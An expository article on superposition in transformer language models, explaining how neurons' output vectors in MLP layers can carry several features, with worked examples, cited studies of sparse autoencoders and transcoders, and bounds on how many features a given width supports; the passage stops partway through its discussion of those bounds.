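# Superposition and Why a Neuron's Output Vector Carries Several Features

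## Neurons, output vectors and the residual stream

Transformer language models do much of their computing in layers of neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its output vector (a list of numbers) to the residual stream, a running state that the rest of the model uses. Training fixes the output vector, so afterwards the neuron can change only the size of the multiple. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer trained networks often find that a single output vector pushes the model towards several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of text than it has dimensions or neurons, so features have to share them. Whether this explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to switch off a neuron or edit its weights to change one behaviour without affecting others.

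### The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. For each token position, the model keeps a vector that starts as the embedding, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

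Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. Unrolling the layer equations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, gives for a model with L pairs of layers:

final stream = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

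The model then multiplies this final vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, and the scores determine the prediction.

The residual stream does no processing. A layer reads from it through a linear map (multiplications and additions only) and writes to it by adding. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Every contribution is a separate term in one sum, so it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed to a prediction. Layer normalization complicates this slightly by rescaling the stream before each layer reads it, but most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights and then ignore it.

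### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer breaks down in the same way, into one term per neuron. Take the older and simpler design first. Neuron i has a vector of reading weights kᵢ, as long as the stream is wide. It takes the dot product of kᵢ with the stream vector x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results; the total is large when x points the way kᵢ points. A nonlinear function f turns that total into the neuron's activation aᵢ. The classic choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Finally the neuron scales its output vector vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the product to the stream. Over all n neurons:

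MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Textbooks usually write the layer as two matrix multiplications with f in between. The arithmetic is the same, and the output vectors are the columns (or rows, depending on the convention) of the second matrix. Some models also add a bias vector, which is the same on every input and belongs to no particular neuron. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) include it in their version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

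A neuron's activation depends on the text, but its output vector vᵢ consists of weights that stay fixed after training. A neuron that fires for two different reasons therefore writes along the same line both times, and its output doesn't indicate which reason applied. Other names for vᵢ include value vector, MLP vector and decoder direction.

The word "fixed" needs a qualification for Google's Gemma 3 models. They apply an extra normalization to the MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the size of one neuron's contribution also depends on the activations of the other neurons in the layer. The weights of this extra step affect the contribution's direction, but they are constant, so the direction still does not vary with the input.

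Each MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio at four to one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists the sizes of recent open models, and in the ordinary (dense) ones the ratio runs from three to six. Llama 3.1 8B has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP layers, so nearly 459,000 output vectors share the same 4,096-dimensional space. Mixture-of-experts models, which keep many small MLPs per layer and run only a few of them on each token, have much higher ratios. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has over 92,000 neurons per layer for a stream of 2,816 dimensions.

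### Key-value memories and vocabulary projection

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made output vectors a subject of study in their own right in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They started from the fact that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, while most analysis had focused on attention. They pointed out that the sum above has almost the form of a key-value memory, in which the reading weights are keys that match patterns in the input and the output vectors are the values stored under those keys.

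To see what the keys matched, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and gave annotators the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. The annotators looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. That average is suggestive, but it may overstate the number of unrelated features, because one neuron's patterns could be closely related (military topics and sentences that end in "base", for instance).

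Geva and colleagues interpreted the values, which are the neurons' output vectors, using what is now called vocabulary projection. This method multiplies an output vector by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with the final residual stream, to get one score per token without running any text through the model. When the activation is positive, the vector promotes the highest-scoring tokens and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones.

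Vocabulary projection assumes that a vector written in the middle of the network can be interpreted as if it were written at the end, an assumption Geva and colleagues called naive. They checked how often an output vector's top token matched the token that followed in the neuron's most activating passage. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5 percent, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 percent, but the great majority of neurons still had no match. Vocabulary projection is therefore useful as a quick first look at an output vector, especially in later layers, but it is a poor guide to any vector that serves as input to another layer instead of contributing directly to the final prediction.

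### Gated neurons and negative activations

The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families all use a gated version of the MLP layer, in which each neuron has two vectors of reading weights. One is the gate and the other the linear input:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) × uᵢ, where gᵢ = w_gate · x and uᵢ = w_in · x

Here σ is a smooth relative of ReLU, either Swish or GELU depending on the model. The layer still adds up aᵢvᵢ, but aᵢ can now be negative. A ReLU neuron could only add a positive multiple of its output vector or add nothing. In a gated neuron, uᵢ can be strongly negative while the gate is open, and the neuron then subtracts a multiple of its output vector from the residual stream, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

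As a result, the sign of vᵢ means nothing by itself. Flipping the signs of both w_in and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token depends on the sign of its activation as well as on vᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one that writes +vᵢ and one that writes −vᵢ.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) examines neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model. The neuron's activation reached +2.76 on C code full of comparison operators and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". According to the paper's decomposition of its output vector, the neuron promotes words like "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative.

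A neuron can also write in a quite different direction from those it reads. Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' reading weights with their output vectors in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of neurons had an output vector closely aligned with either of their reading directions (a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). For the others, a list of the passages that activate the neuron gives rather little information about the direction in which it writes.

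### One neuron in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a neuron has gate weights (1, 0, 0), linear input weights (0, 1, −1) and output vector v = (0.2, 0, 0.4). Let σ be ReLU to simplify the arithmetic.

| Stream before | Gate g | Linear input u | Activation a | Neuron adds a × v | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | (0.4, 0, 0.8) | (2.4, 1, 0.8) |
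| (2, 0, 1.5) | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | (−0.6, 0, −1.2) | (1.4, 0, 0.3) |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

On the first input the neuron adds twice its output vector. On the second the gate is just as open, but the linear input is negative, so the neuron subtracts three times the vector. On the third the gate is shut. (With Swish in place of ReLU the three activations would be about 1.76, −2.64 and −0.27; Swish dips a little below zero for negative inputs, so the shut gate leaks slightly.)

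The third coordinate always moves twice as far as the first, and in the same direction. If later layers use the first coordinate as evidence that the text is French and the third as evidence that a date comes next, this neuron cannot change one without changing the other. Another neuron could cancel the unwanted change.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the output to come, that the network represents internally, such as "the text is French" or "a date comes next". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives other examples, including "this text is Python code", "this text is a Bible verse" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". Only a few of all the features are present on any one input, a condition called sparsity. For example, few passages are Bible verses, and fewer still mention the Eiffel Tower.

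The working assumption in most of this literature is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. A layer writes the feature by adding a vector in that direction. A later layer reads it by taking the dot product of the stream with that direction, and the size of the result shows how strongly the feature is present. The main argument for this assumption is that transformers are built out of additions and matrix multiplications, which makes directions the easiest thing for them to use. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak version, that only some are. They find good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. The weak version is enough to address most questions about output vectors, though it leaves open the possibility that some of what a vector carries is not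 a direction with a nameable meaning.

In the three-dimensional example, each feature had its own coordinate, but nothing in a real model requires this. If you rotated the whole residual stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, you would get the same model, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special standing. The neurons inside an MLP layer are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. That gave researchers some reason to hope for one feature per neuron. According to the glossary, this is mostly true for InceptionV1, an image classifier, but "at best only slightly true for transformers". Shabalin and Piotrowski, among others, have since partly reopened the question.

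In language models, researchers often found polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. Neuron 9005, which responds to C code and to "wasn't until", is an example. Polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. Its counterpart on the output side is a mixed output vector, which carries two or more features, like the French-and-dates vector above.

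Superposition, the usual explanation for both, means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, since a network can have polysemantic neurons for other reasons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features outnumber dimensions and overlap, researchers can't read them off the coordinates and have to search for their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for that search. It takes activations from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and learns to rebuild each one as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a single feature, and they label the directions by looking at the texts on which they are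 active.

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer produced it. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input, with only a few of its units active at a time. One published transcoder for Gemma 3 4B replaces a layer of 10,240 neurons with about 262,000 units, of which about 47 are active on an average token. Each unit has reading weights and an output direction, just as a neuron does, so researchers can compare the two to check whether a unit is new or duplicates an existing neuron.

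## What it means for an output vector to encode several features

The claim that an output vector encodes a feature can mean any of three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

- **Overlap:** the vector has a nonzero dot product with the feature's direction.
- **Decomposition:** the vector is close to a sum of a few feature directions with sizeable coefficients, and this feature's direction is one of them.
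- **Use:** later layers or the final prediction change because of the part of the vector that lies along the feature's direction.

Checking whether a neuron's output vector overlaps with a feature's direction takes one dot product. Decomposing the vector into several features requires a dictionary of candidate directions. Testing whether the model uses one of those features requires running the model with that feature's part of the vector changed.

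### How much overlap chance produces

Two vectors picked at random are almost never exactly perpendicular, so almost every vector has a nonzero dot product with almost every direction. A dot product is evidence that an output vector encodes a feature only if it is larger than chance would produce.

The chance level is easy to work out. Take a random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, and compare it with 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squares of its cosines with those directions add up to 1. No direction is favoured, so each square averages 1/4,096 and a typical cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016. In so many dimensions the cosines follow a bell curve almost exactly, with 1/64 as its standard deviation. About 0.0063 percent of a bell curve lies more than four standard deviations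 from the middle. With a million feature directions to compare against, that gives:

1,000,000 × 0.000063 ≈ 63

So about 60 of the million features would have a cosine beyond ±0.0625 with a vector that encodes no features, and the best match would reach nearly 0.08. Anyone who sorted the features by overlap and looked only at the top of the list could mistake these matches for encoded features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski use a much stricter cutoff of 0.5, which would be 32 standard deviations at this width. They trained an SAE with 262,144 directions on the output of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. For 4.39 percent of those directions, both the reading weights and the output direction passed the cutoff with the same neuron's output vector, while chance would have produced none.

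### Decomposition depends on the dictionary

Decomposition asks for more, because the chosen directions have to account for the vector:

v ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_k f_k, with k small

For the random vector above, the three best-aligned directions out of a million would account for only about 2 percent of its squared length. If three directions account for most of a real output vector's squared length, chance alone does not explain the alignment.

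The vector alone doesn't determine which three features it encodes. A dictionary with more directions than the stream has dimensions always contains some that can be built from others, so the same vector has infinitely many exact decompositions. Requiring few terms narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because the shortest decomposition depends on which entries the dictionary contains. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1) and a neuron's output vector is (1, 1). The vector is then the sum of two features, blue and square. If we add an entry for "blue square" at (0.71, 0.71), the same vector can be written as 1.41 times that single entry, so the shortest description now has one feature instead of two, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

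In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use colours and shapes in this way to explain what they found in trained SAEs. SAE training penalizes the number of active directions, so a large dictionary can reduce the penalty by storing a combination of features as one direction. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE split a direction for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A neuron that wrote exactly the Einstein direction would therefore carry one feature under the first dictionary and three under the second.

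The features an SAE produces also depend on its size. Earlier work had found a single feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) that split into three in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 directions. The larger SAEs split and recombined the features of the smaller ones, and also contained directions for information that the smaller ones did not capture. The researchers doubt that simply making SAEs larger will produce one correct list of features, and suggest choosing a size to suit the task.

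Accurate reconstruction doesn't settle this either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A count of the features in an output vector is thus always relative to some dictionary, and I would be wary of any count given without one.

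### Whether anything uses the component

An output vector can have a well-supported component that makes no difference to the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is only represented from information that later computation uses, and recommends selectively removing or changing the information to see whether that computation changes. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how several disciplines think about representation, adds that information may be present in a format that later processes cannot access. For example, with a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects. Format is less of a problem for output vectors because the linear maps of later layers can read a direction, but it remains uncertain whether any later layer does.

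For a feature direction f of length 1, the basic test replaces the output vector v with

v′ = v − (v · f) f

and compares the model's predictions on many texts before and after.

The difference between overlap and use is clear in a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a stream of only 256 dimensions and estimated the effect of each connection between what one part of the model writes and what another part reads. For the token "IN", the largest direct connection to the output promotes "utions", as if to complete a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection had roughly a thousandth of the effect of the token's most effective connections, and that small effect made the predictions worse.

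Their transcoder for the MLP layer provides an example closer to a neuron. One unit responded mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, yet its output direction most strongly promoted tokens in Arabic script, and those connections were useless or harmful. Another unit, for Chinese text, most strongly promoted tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those connections did help. Vocabulary projection would have given a misleading description of the first unit and a good one of the second, and the size of the scores would not have shown which description was accurate. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had already built artificial examples in which useful and useless connections overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them.

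A large overlap can have little effect because of how scores become probabilities. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a one-in-a-million chance raises that chance to about seven in a million, while adding 0.5 to the score of a token at 20 percent raises it to 29 percent. A neuron can therefore promote a token strongly with almost no effect if it never fires where that token is plausible.

Conversely, a component too small to appear in any short decomposition can still matter if many neurons write along the same direction. If a thousand neurons each contribute 0.03, the total is 30.

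### What evidence each sense needs

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. They wrote the levels for features in a layer's activations, and the right-hand column below applies them to an output vector.

| Level | Evidence required | For an output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a baseline that ignores them | The stream contains information about the feature |
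| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a set accuracy | Later layers of that kind could read the feature |
| 3. Identification | Researchers recover the feature's direction, as well as its value | There is a definite direction to compare the vector with |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | A sum of a few directions can stand in for the vector |
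| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route | Removing one component has the expected effect |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | The decomposition predicts what a new edit will do |

A dot product by itself doesn't even reach level 1, since it involves neither text nor behaviour. Overlap is meaningful only if the direction already has level 3 support and the value is well above chance. A claim of decomposition needs level 3 support for every direction in the sum. Level 4 evidence helps to show that the sum leaves out nothing important, but it can't distinguish between sums that rebuild the same vector, such as "blue plus square" and "blue square". A claim that the features are used needs level 5 support.

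Evidence at the lower levels can be easy to obtain. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical result that suitable random one-layer networks already make every "A and B" combination of their inputs readable by a linear map. A probe could therefore find a feature in an untrained network. Even when a direction is known to affect behaviour, the SAE features most closely aligned with it may not be the ones that carry its effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines whether they are, starting from such a direction.

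### One activation scales everything

Suppose a neuron's output vector really is the sum of two feature directions. When the neuron has activation a, it adds

a × v = (a × c₁) f₁ + (a × c₂) f₂

Training fixed c₁ and c₂, so the neuron always writes the two features in the same proportion, as it did with the French and date features in the three-dimensional example. It can write more or less of both, but it cannot write one without the other.

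On the reading side, by contrast, several different inputs can each trigger the neuron without the others. Avrahamy and colleagues note in their method for decomposing neurons that different inputs activate different components of the reading weights, while all the components of the output vector contribute whenever the neuron fires.

A gated neuron is slightly more flexible because its activation can be positive or negative. Neuron 9005 promotes either "negative" or "until", depending on that sign. The activation scales the whole output vector, however, so whenever the neuron promotes "until", it also suppresses "negative". This may have little effect if "negative" was unlikely anyway.

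The constraint applies only to what one neuron writes. Other neurons can compensate for it, and later nonlinear steps can turn a constant proportion in the residual stream into very different effects on the prediction.

This also makes mixtures easy to miss when using an SAE to look for them. Features that reach the stream mainly through one neuron mostly arrive together, in a fixed proportion, so an SAE can use fewer terms by storing the neuron's whole output vector as a single dictionary entry. The mixture would then look like one feature. Some of the close matches that Shabalin and Piotrowski found could in principle be mixtures of this kind, although a close match would be equally expected if the neuron had a single function.

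### Three situations that look alike

An output vector might promote a dozen tokens because unrelated features share the neuron, because the tokens reflect attributes that belong together, or because many words express one broad feature. Superposition is meant to explain only the first case.

A broad feature is the easiest to mistake for a mixture. A vector that promotes "pitcher", "inning" and "umpire" may carry just one feature, baseball, so the number of promoted words is a poor guide to the number of features. Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work that found such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Their output vectors promote tokens for a single concept, and ablating them makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

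Attributes that belong together are harder to classify. If a neuron fires only on the name Michael Jordan and writes "basketball", "Chicago" and "Bulls", a model might well use these attributes separately, so they can count as three features. But writing them in fixed proportions isn't a problem, because all three are appropriate whenever the neuron fires. Whether the vector holds one feature or three may even be the wrong question. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a code with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can find "red" in this code, although Olah thinks it has no "red" feature, only features for red circles, red squares and so on.

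A team at Google DeepMind checked in 2023 whether a language model stores facts about a person in bundles like this. They took nine facts about Jordan that the model got right, replaced the activation of each neuron in five early MLP layers with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured how much worse the model did on each fact. If the neurons wrote whole bundles, the same ones should have mattered for every fact. Instead, the effects on different facts were very weakly correlated, except for the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both are years. The test covered only one athlete, and ablating single neurons can mislead if others compensate, but the result is evidence against bundles as the general rule.

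The same team considered a neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played for San Antonio. The "basketball" in its output vector is right for both players, but the "Chicago" is right only for Jordan. Because the vector's proportions are fixed, the neuron cannot leave out "Chicago" when Duncan's name appears. A single vector can thus contain both a harmless grouping of features and one that causes errors. Superposition offers one explanation for why training would produce the second kind, though unrelated features can also end up sharing a neuron in a network with spare capacity.

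## The argument from more features than dimensions and neurons

The idea of superposition began with word embeddings. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for separate topics. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "tie", whose vector combines one part close to clothing words with another close to words about competition results. In 2020 Chris Olah's group applied the idea to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), now the standard reference, sets out the argument in full and tests part of it on very small networks.

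The argument has four premises:

1. A network represents features as directions.
2. There are more useful features than the network has dimensions or neurons.
3. Features are sparse.
4. Training accepts some interference between features in exchange for representing more of them.

If all four hold, feature directions overlap and some neurons have to serve several features.

### Features as directions

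Suppose a model represents m features in a space of d dimensions. Feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and, on any given input, a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. According to the first premise, the model's vector h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

or h = Wf for short, where the columns of W are the directions and f lists the values. The simplest way to read feature i back is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

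wᵢ · h = fᵢ + (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j)

The sum in brackets is the interference. Multiplying h by the transpose of W reads all the features at once and gives WᵀWf. The matrix WᵀW has a row and a column for every feature, and its diagonal entries are all 1. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ, which is how much of feature j leaks into the reading of feature i.

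Some features do not fit this picture. Shi and colleagues cite findings that certain quantities in trained language models vary along curved surfaces and that certain concepts take up several dimensions. These findings limit the first premise, but they do little to relieve the shortage of dimensions, since a feature that takes up several leaves fewer for the others.

Storing a feature along a direction does not guarantee that a later layer can read it with a dot product. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call storage along a direction linear representation and readability by dot product linear accessibility. They also point out that the best vector for reading a feature need not be the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" is the direction (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The reading vector (1, −0.75) has a dot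 product of 1 with "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with "happy", so it recovers the cat value perfectly. Overlapping directions therefore cause interference only if later layers use reading vectors that pick up the overlap. But when m features share d dimensions and m is greater than d, no choice of reading vectors can remove all the interference, because the table of dot products between reading vectors and feature directions has rank at most d and a perfect table would need rank m.

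### Whether features outnumber dimensions

Nobody has counted the features in a trained language model. The usual argument for the second premise is that text mentions so many people, places, facts and turns of phrase that a model couldn't predict it well with only a few thousand features. This shows that more features would be useful, but it doesn't show that the model has them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, makes this objection by pointing out that the world might contain ten million features and a model of width 10,000 might represent only ten of them.

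The largest feature counts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest SAE had 34 million directions, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Even this SAE seemed incomplete, since the model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found directions for only about 60 percent of them. They found that rarer concepts needed larger SAEs, and estimated that an SAE would need about a billion active directions to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

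Twelve million is far more than the width of any open model mentioned so far, but it is a count of SAE directions, and Leask and colleagues found that this count depends on the size of the SAE. A missing direction also doesn't prove that many more features remain undiscovered. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City without a direction for the city itself.

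The count also depends on what qualifies as a feature. In an example adapted from the Alignment Forum post, a library has books in three genres and four languages. This could be described as twelve kinds of book, seven yes-or-no features (such as "is in Hindi" and "is fantasy"), or two variables (language and genre). Still, the premise requires only a modest number of features. For 12 million SAE directions to correspond to fewer than 10,000 features, the SAE would have to overcount more than a thousandfold. That seems unlikely, though no experiment has ruled it out.

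### How much the directions must overlap

Once there are more features than dimensions, some pair of directions must overlap by at least a certain amount. For directions of length 1, the Welch bound gives that amount:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, m is 3 and d is 2, so the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5. Three directions spaced evenly, at 120 degrees, meet this bound because every pair has a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5, so no other arrangement can do better.

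The bound is much lower in high dimensions. For a million directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, it is about 0.0156, practically the same as the typical overlap of 1/64 between two random vectors. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. So when there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, but the overlap between any two features can be tiny. These overlaps become a problem when many features are active together and their small contributions to a reading add up.

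### Sparsity

The smallest example of superposition has two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout takes ReLU(h) as the value of the first feature and ReLU(−h) as the value of the second. This is correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the readout gives 0 for both.

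That failure has probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99 percent at p = 0.01 and approaches 100 percent as the features get rarer. The best linear readout recovers only 50 percent at any p, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear map cannot filter it out. Storing both features in opposite directions gives an expected squared error of 2p², or 0.0002 at p = 0.01, compared with p, or 0.01, if the network stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent.

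When too many features are active at once, it can be impossible to recover their values by any method. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue placed at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each point corresponds to only one combination of values.

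The evidence that features in language models are sparse is again indirect. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had fewer than 300 active directions on an average token, out of a million or more. But SAE training penalizes activity, which partly explains the small number. The SAEs' reconstructions also explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the stream, so up to 35 percent was left unexplained and may not be sparse. The library example raises another doubt, since every book has a language and only the yes-or-no version of the feature ("is in Hindi") is sparse.

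Real features also occur together more often than the independent ones in these examples. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". If their directions are similar, each strengthens the reading of the other. This is useful in most texts but misleading in one about Christmas in July.

### Trading interference for features

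Elhage and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that training can produce superposition. Their toy networks received lists of artificial features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wf, rebuilt list = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of learned offsets. The directions in W can have any length, and a feature whose direction has length zero is not represented. The loss (the error that training reduces) was the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, with each feature weighted by an importance the researchers chose. For comparison, they also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

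In one experiment, networks with five dimensions received 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear version represented the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it also represented some of the less important ones, in pairs with opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the represented features shared dimensions, including the most important ones.

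The loss explains why. When only one feature is active, with value 1, and we add up the cases for each feature i in turn, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing more features reduces the sum on the left, while interference increases the sum on the right. ReLU removes negative interference, so opposite directions cost nothing here. A slightly negative offset also removes small positive overlaps, at the price of weakening the true readings. In the linear version the interference term is (wᵢ · wⱼ)², which penalizes overlap of either sign, and an extra feature is never worth the cost.

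The change from one solution to another is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were active from every input to one in a hundred. The networks either left out the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or represented the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and a direct calculation of which solution had the lowest loss predicted similar boundaries.

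When the toy model had many equally important features, their directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues described these shapes by calculating the share of a dimension that each feature gets. If all the directions have length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. For three directions at 120 degrees to each other, this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured shares clustered at 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that this regularity was at least partly specific to their toy model.

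Their results on correlated features are probably more relevant to language models. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, neighbouring directions if there was less, and a single shared direction if there was very little. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. If language models work similarly, many of the features that share space will be ones that rarely appear in the same text.

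Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of roughly full length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. In wider networks, more features had full-length directions, until all of them did. The width needed for this grew roughly as k log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features. These results partly answer the worry that a model might represent only ten features out of ten million. The narrow toy networks left most features out, but at every width the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

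Toy networks are only weak evidence about the fourth premise in language models, which are trained to predict text rather than to rebuild a list of features. The Alignment Forum post also argues that the toy loss penalizes even tiny positive interference, which real networks probably learn to ignore. If so, superposition would hurt performance less in real networks than in the toy model. Interference still seems to do some harm, though. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Kong and colleagues in which reducing interference improved performance without adding parameters. Training also doesn't always find the best solution, so features can share a neuron for reasons unrelated to any shortage of dimensions or neurons.

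### How many active features a given width can support

How wide the space must be depends on how later layers read it and on whether the readings must be right for every combination of features or only for typical ones. In a space of d dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is around 1/√d. If k other features are active and their overlaps have random signs, the interference mostly cancels and comes to about √(k/d). If all the overlaps have the same sign, it comes to about k/√d. Keeping the interference below a fixed level therefore takes a width proportional to k in the typical case and to k² in the worst case. Four results, three of them from 2026, make this precise:

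| Readout | Combinations it must handle | Width for k active features out of m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Between about (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m | Garg and colleagues |
| Linear | Typical | k log m is enough | Vompa |
| Linear, then offset and ReLU | Typical | Roughly k log m is enough, if directions are well spread | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Search for a sparse list of values that adds up to h | All | k log(m/k) is enough | Compressed sensing, from the 2000s |

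Vompa's version has explicit constants. If the directions are random, no feature has a value larger than 1 and there is no other noise, then the chance that any reading is off by ε or more is at most δ when

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

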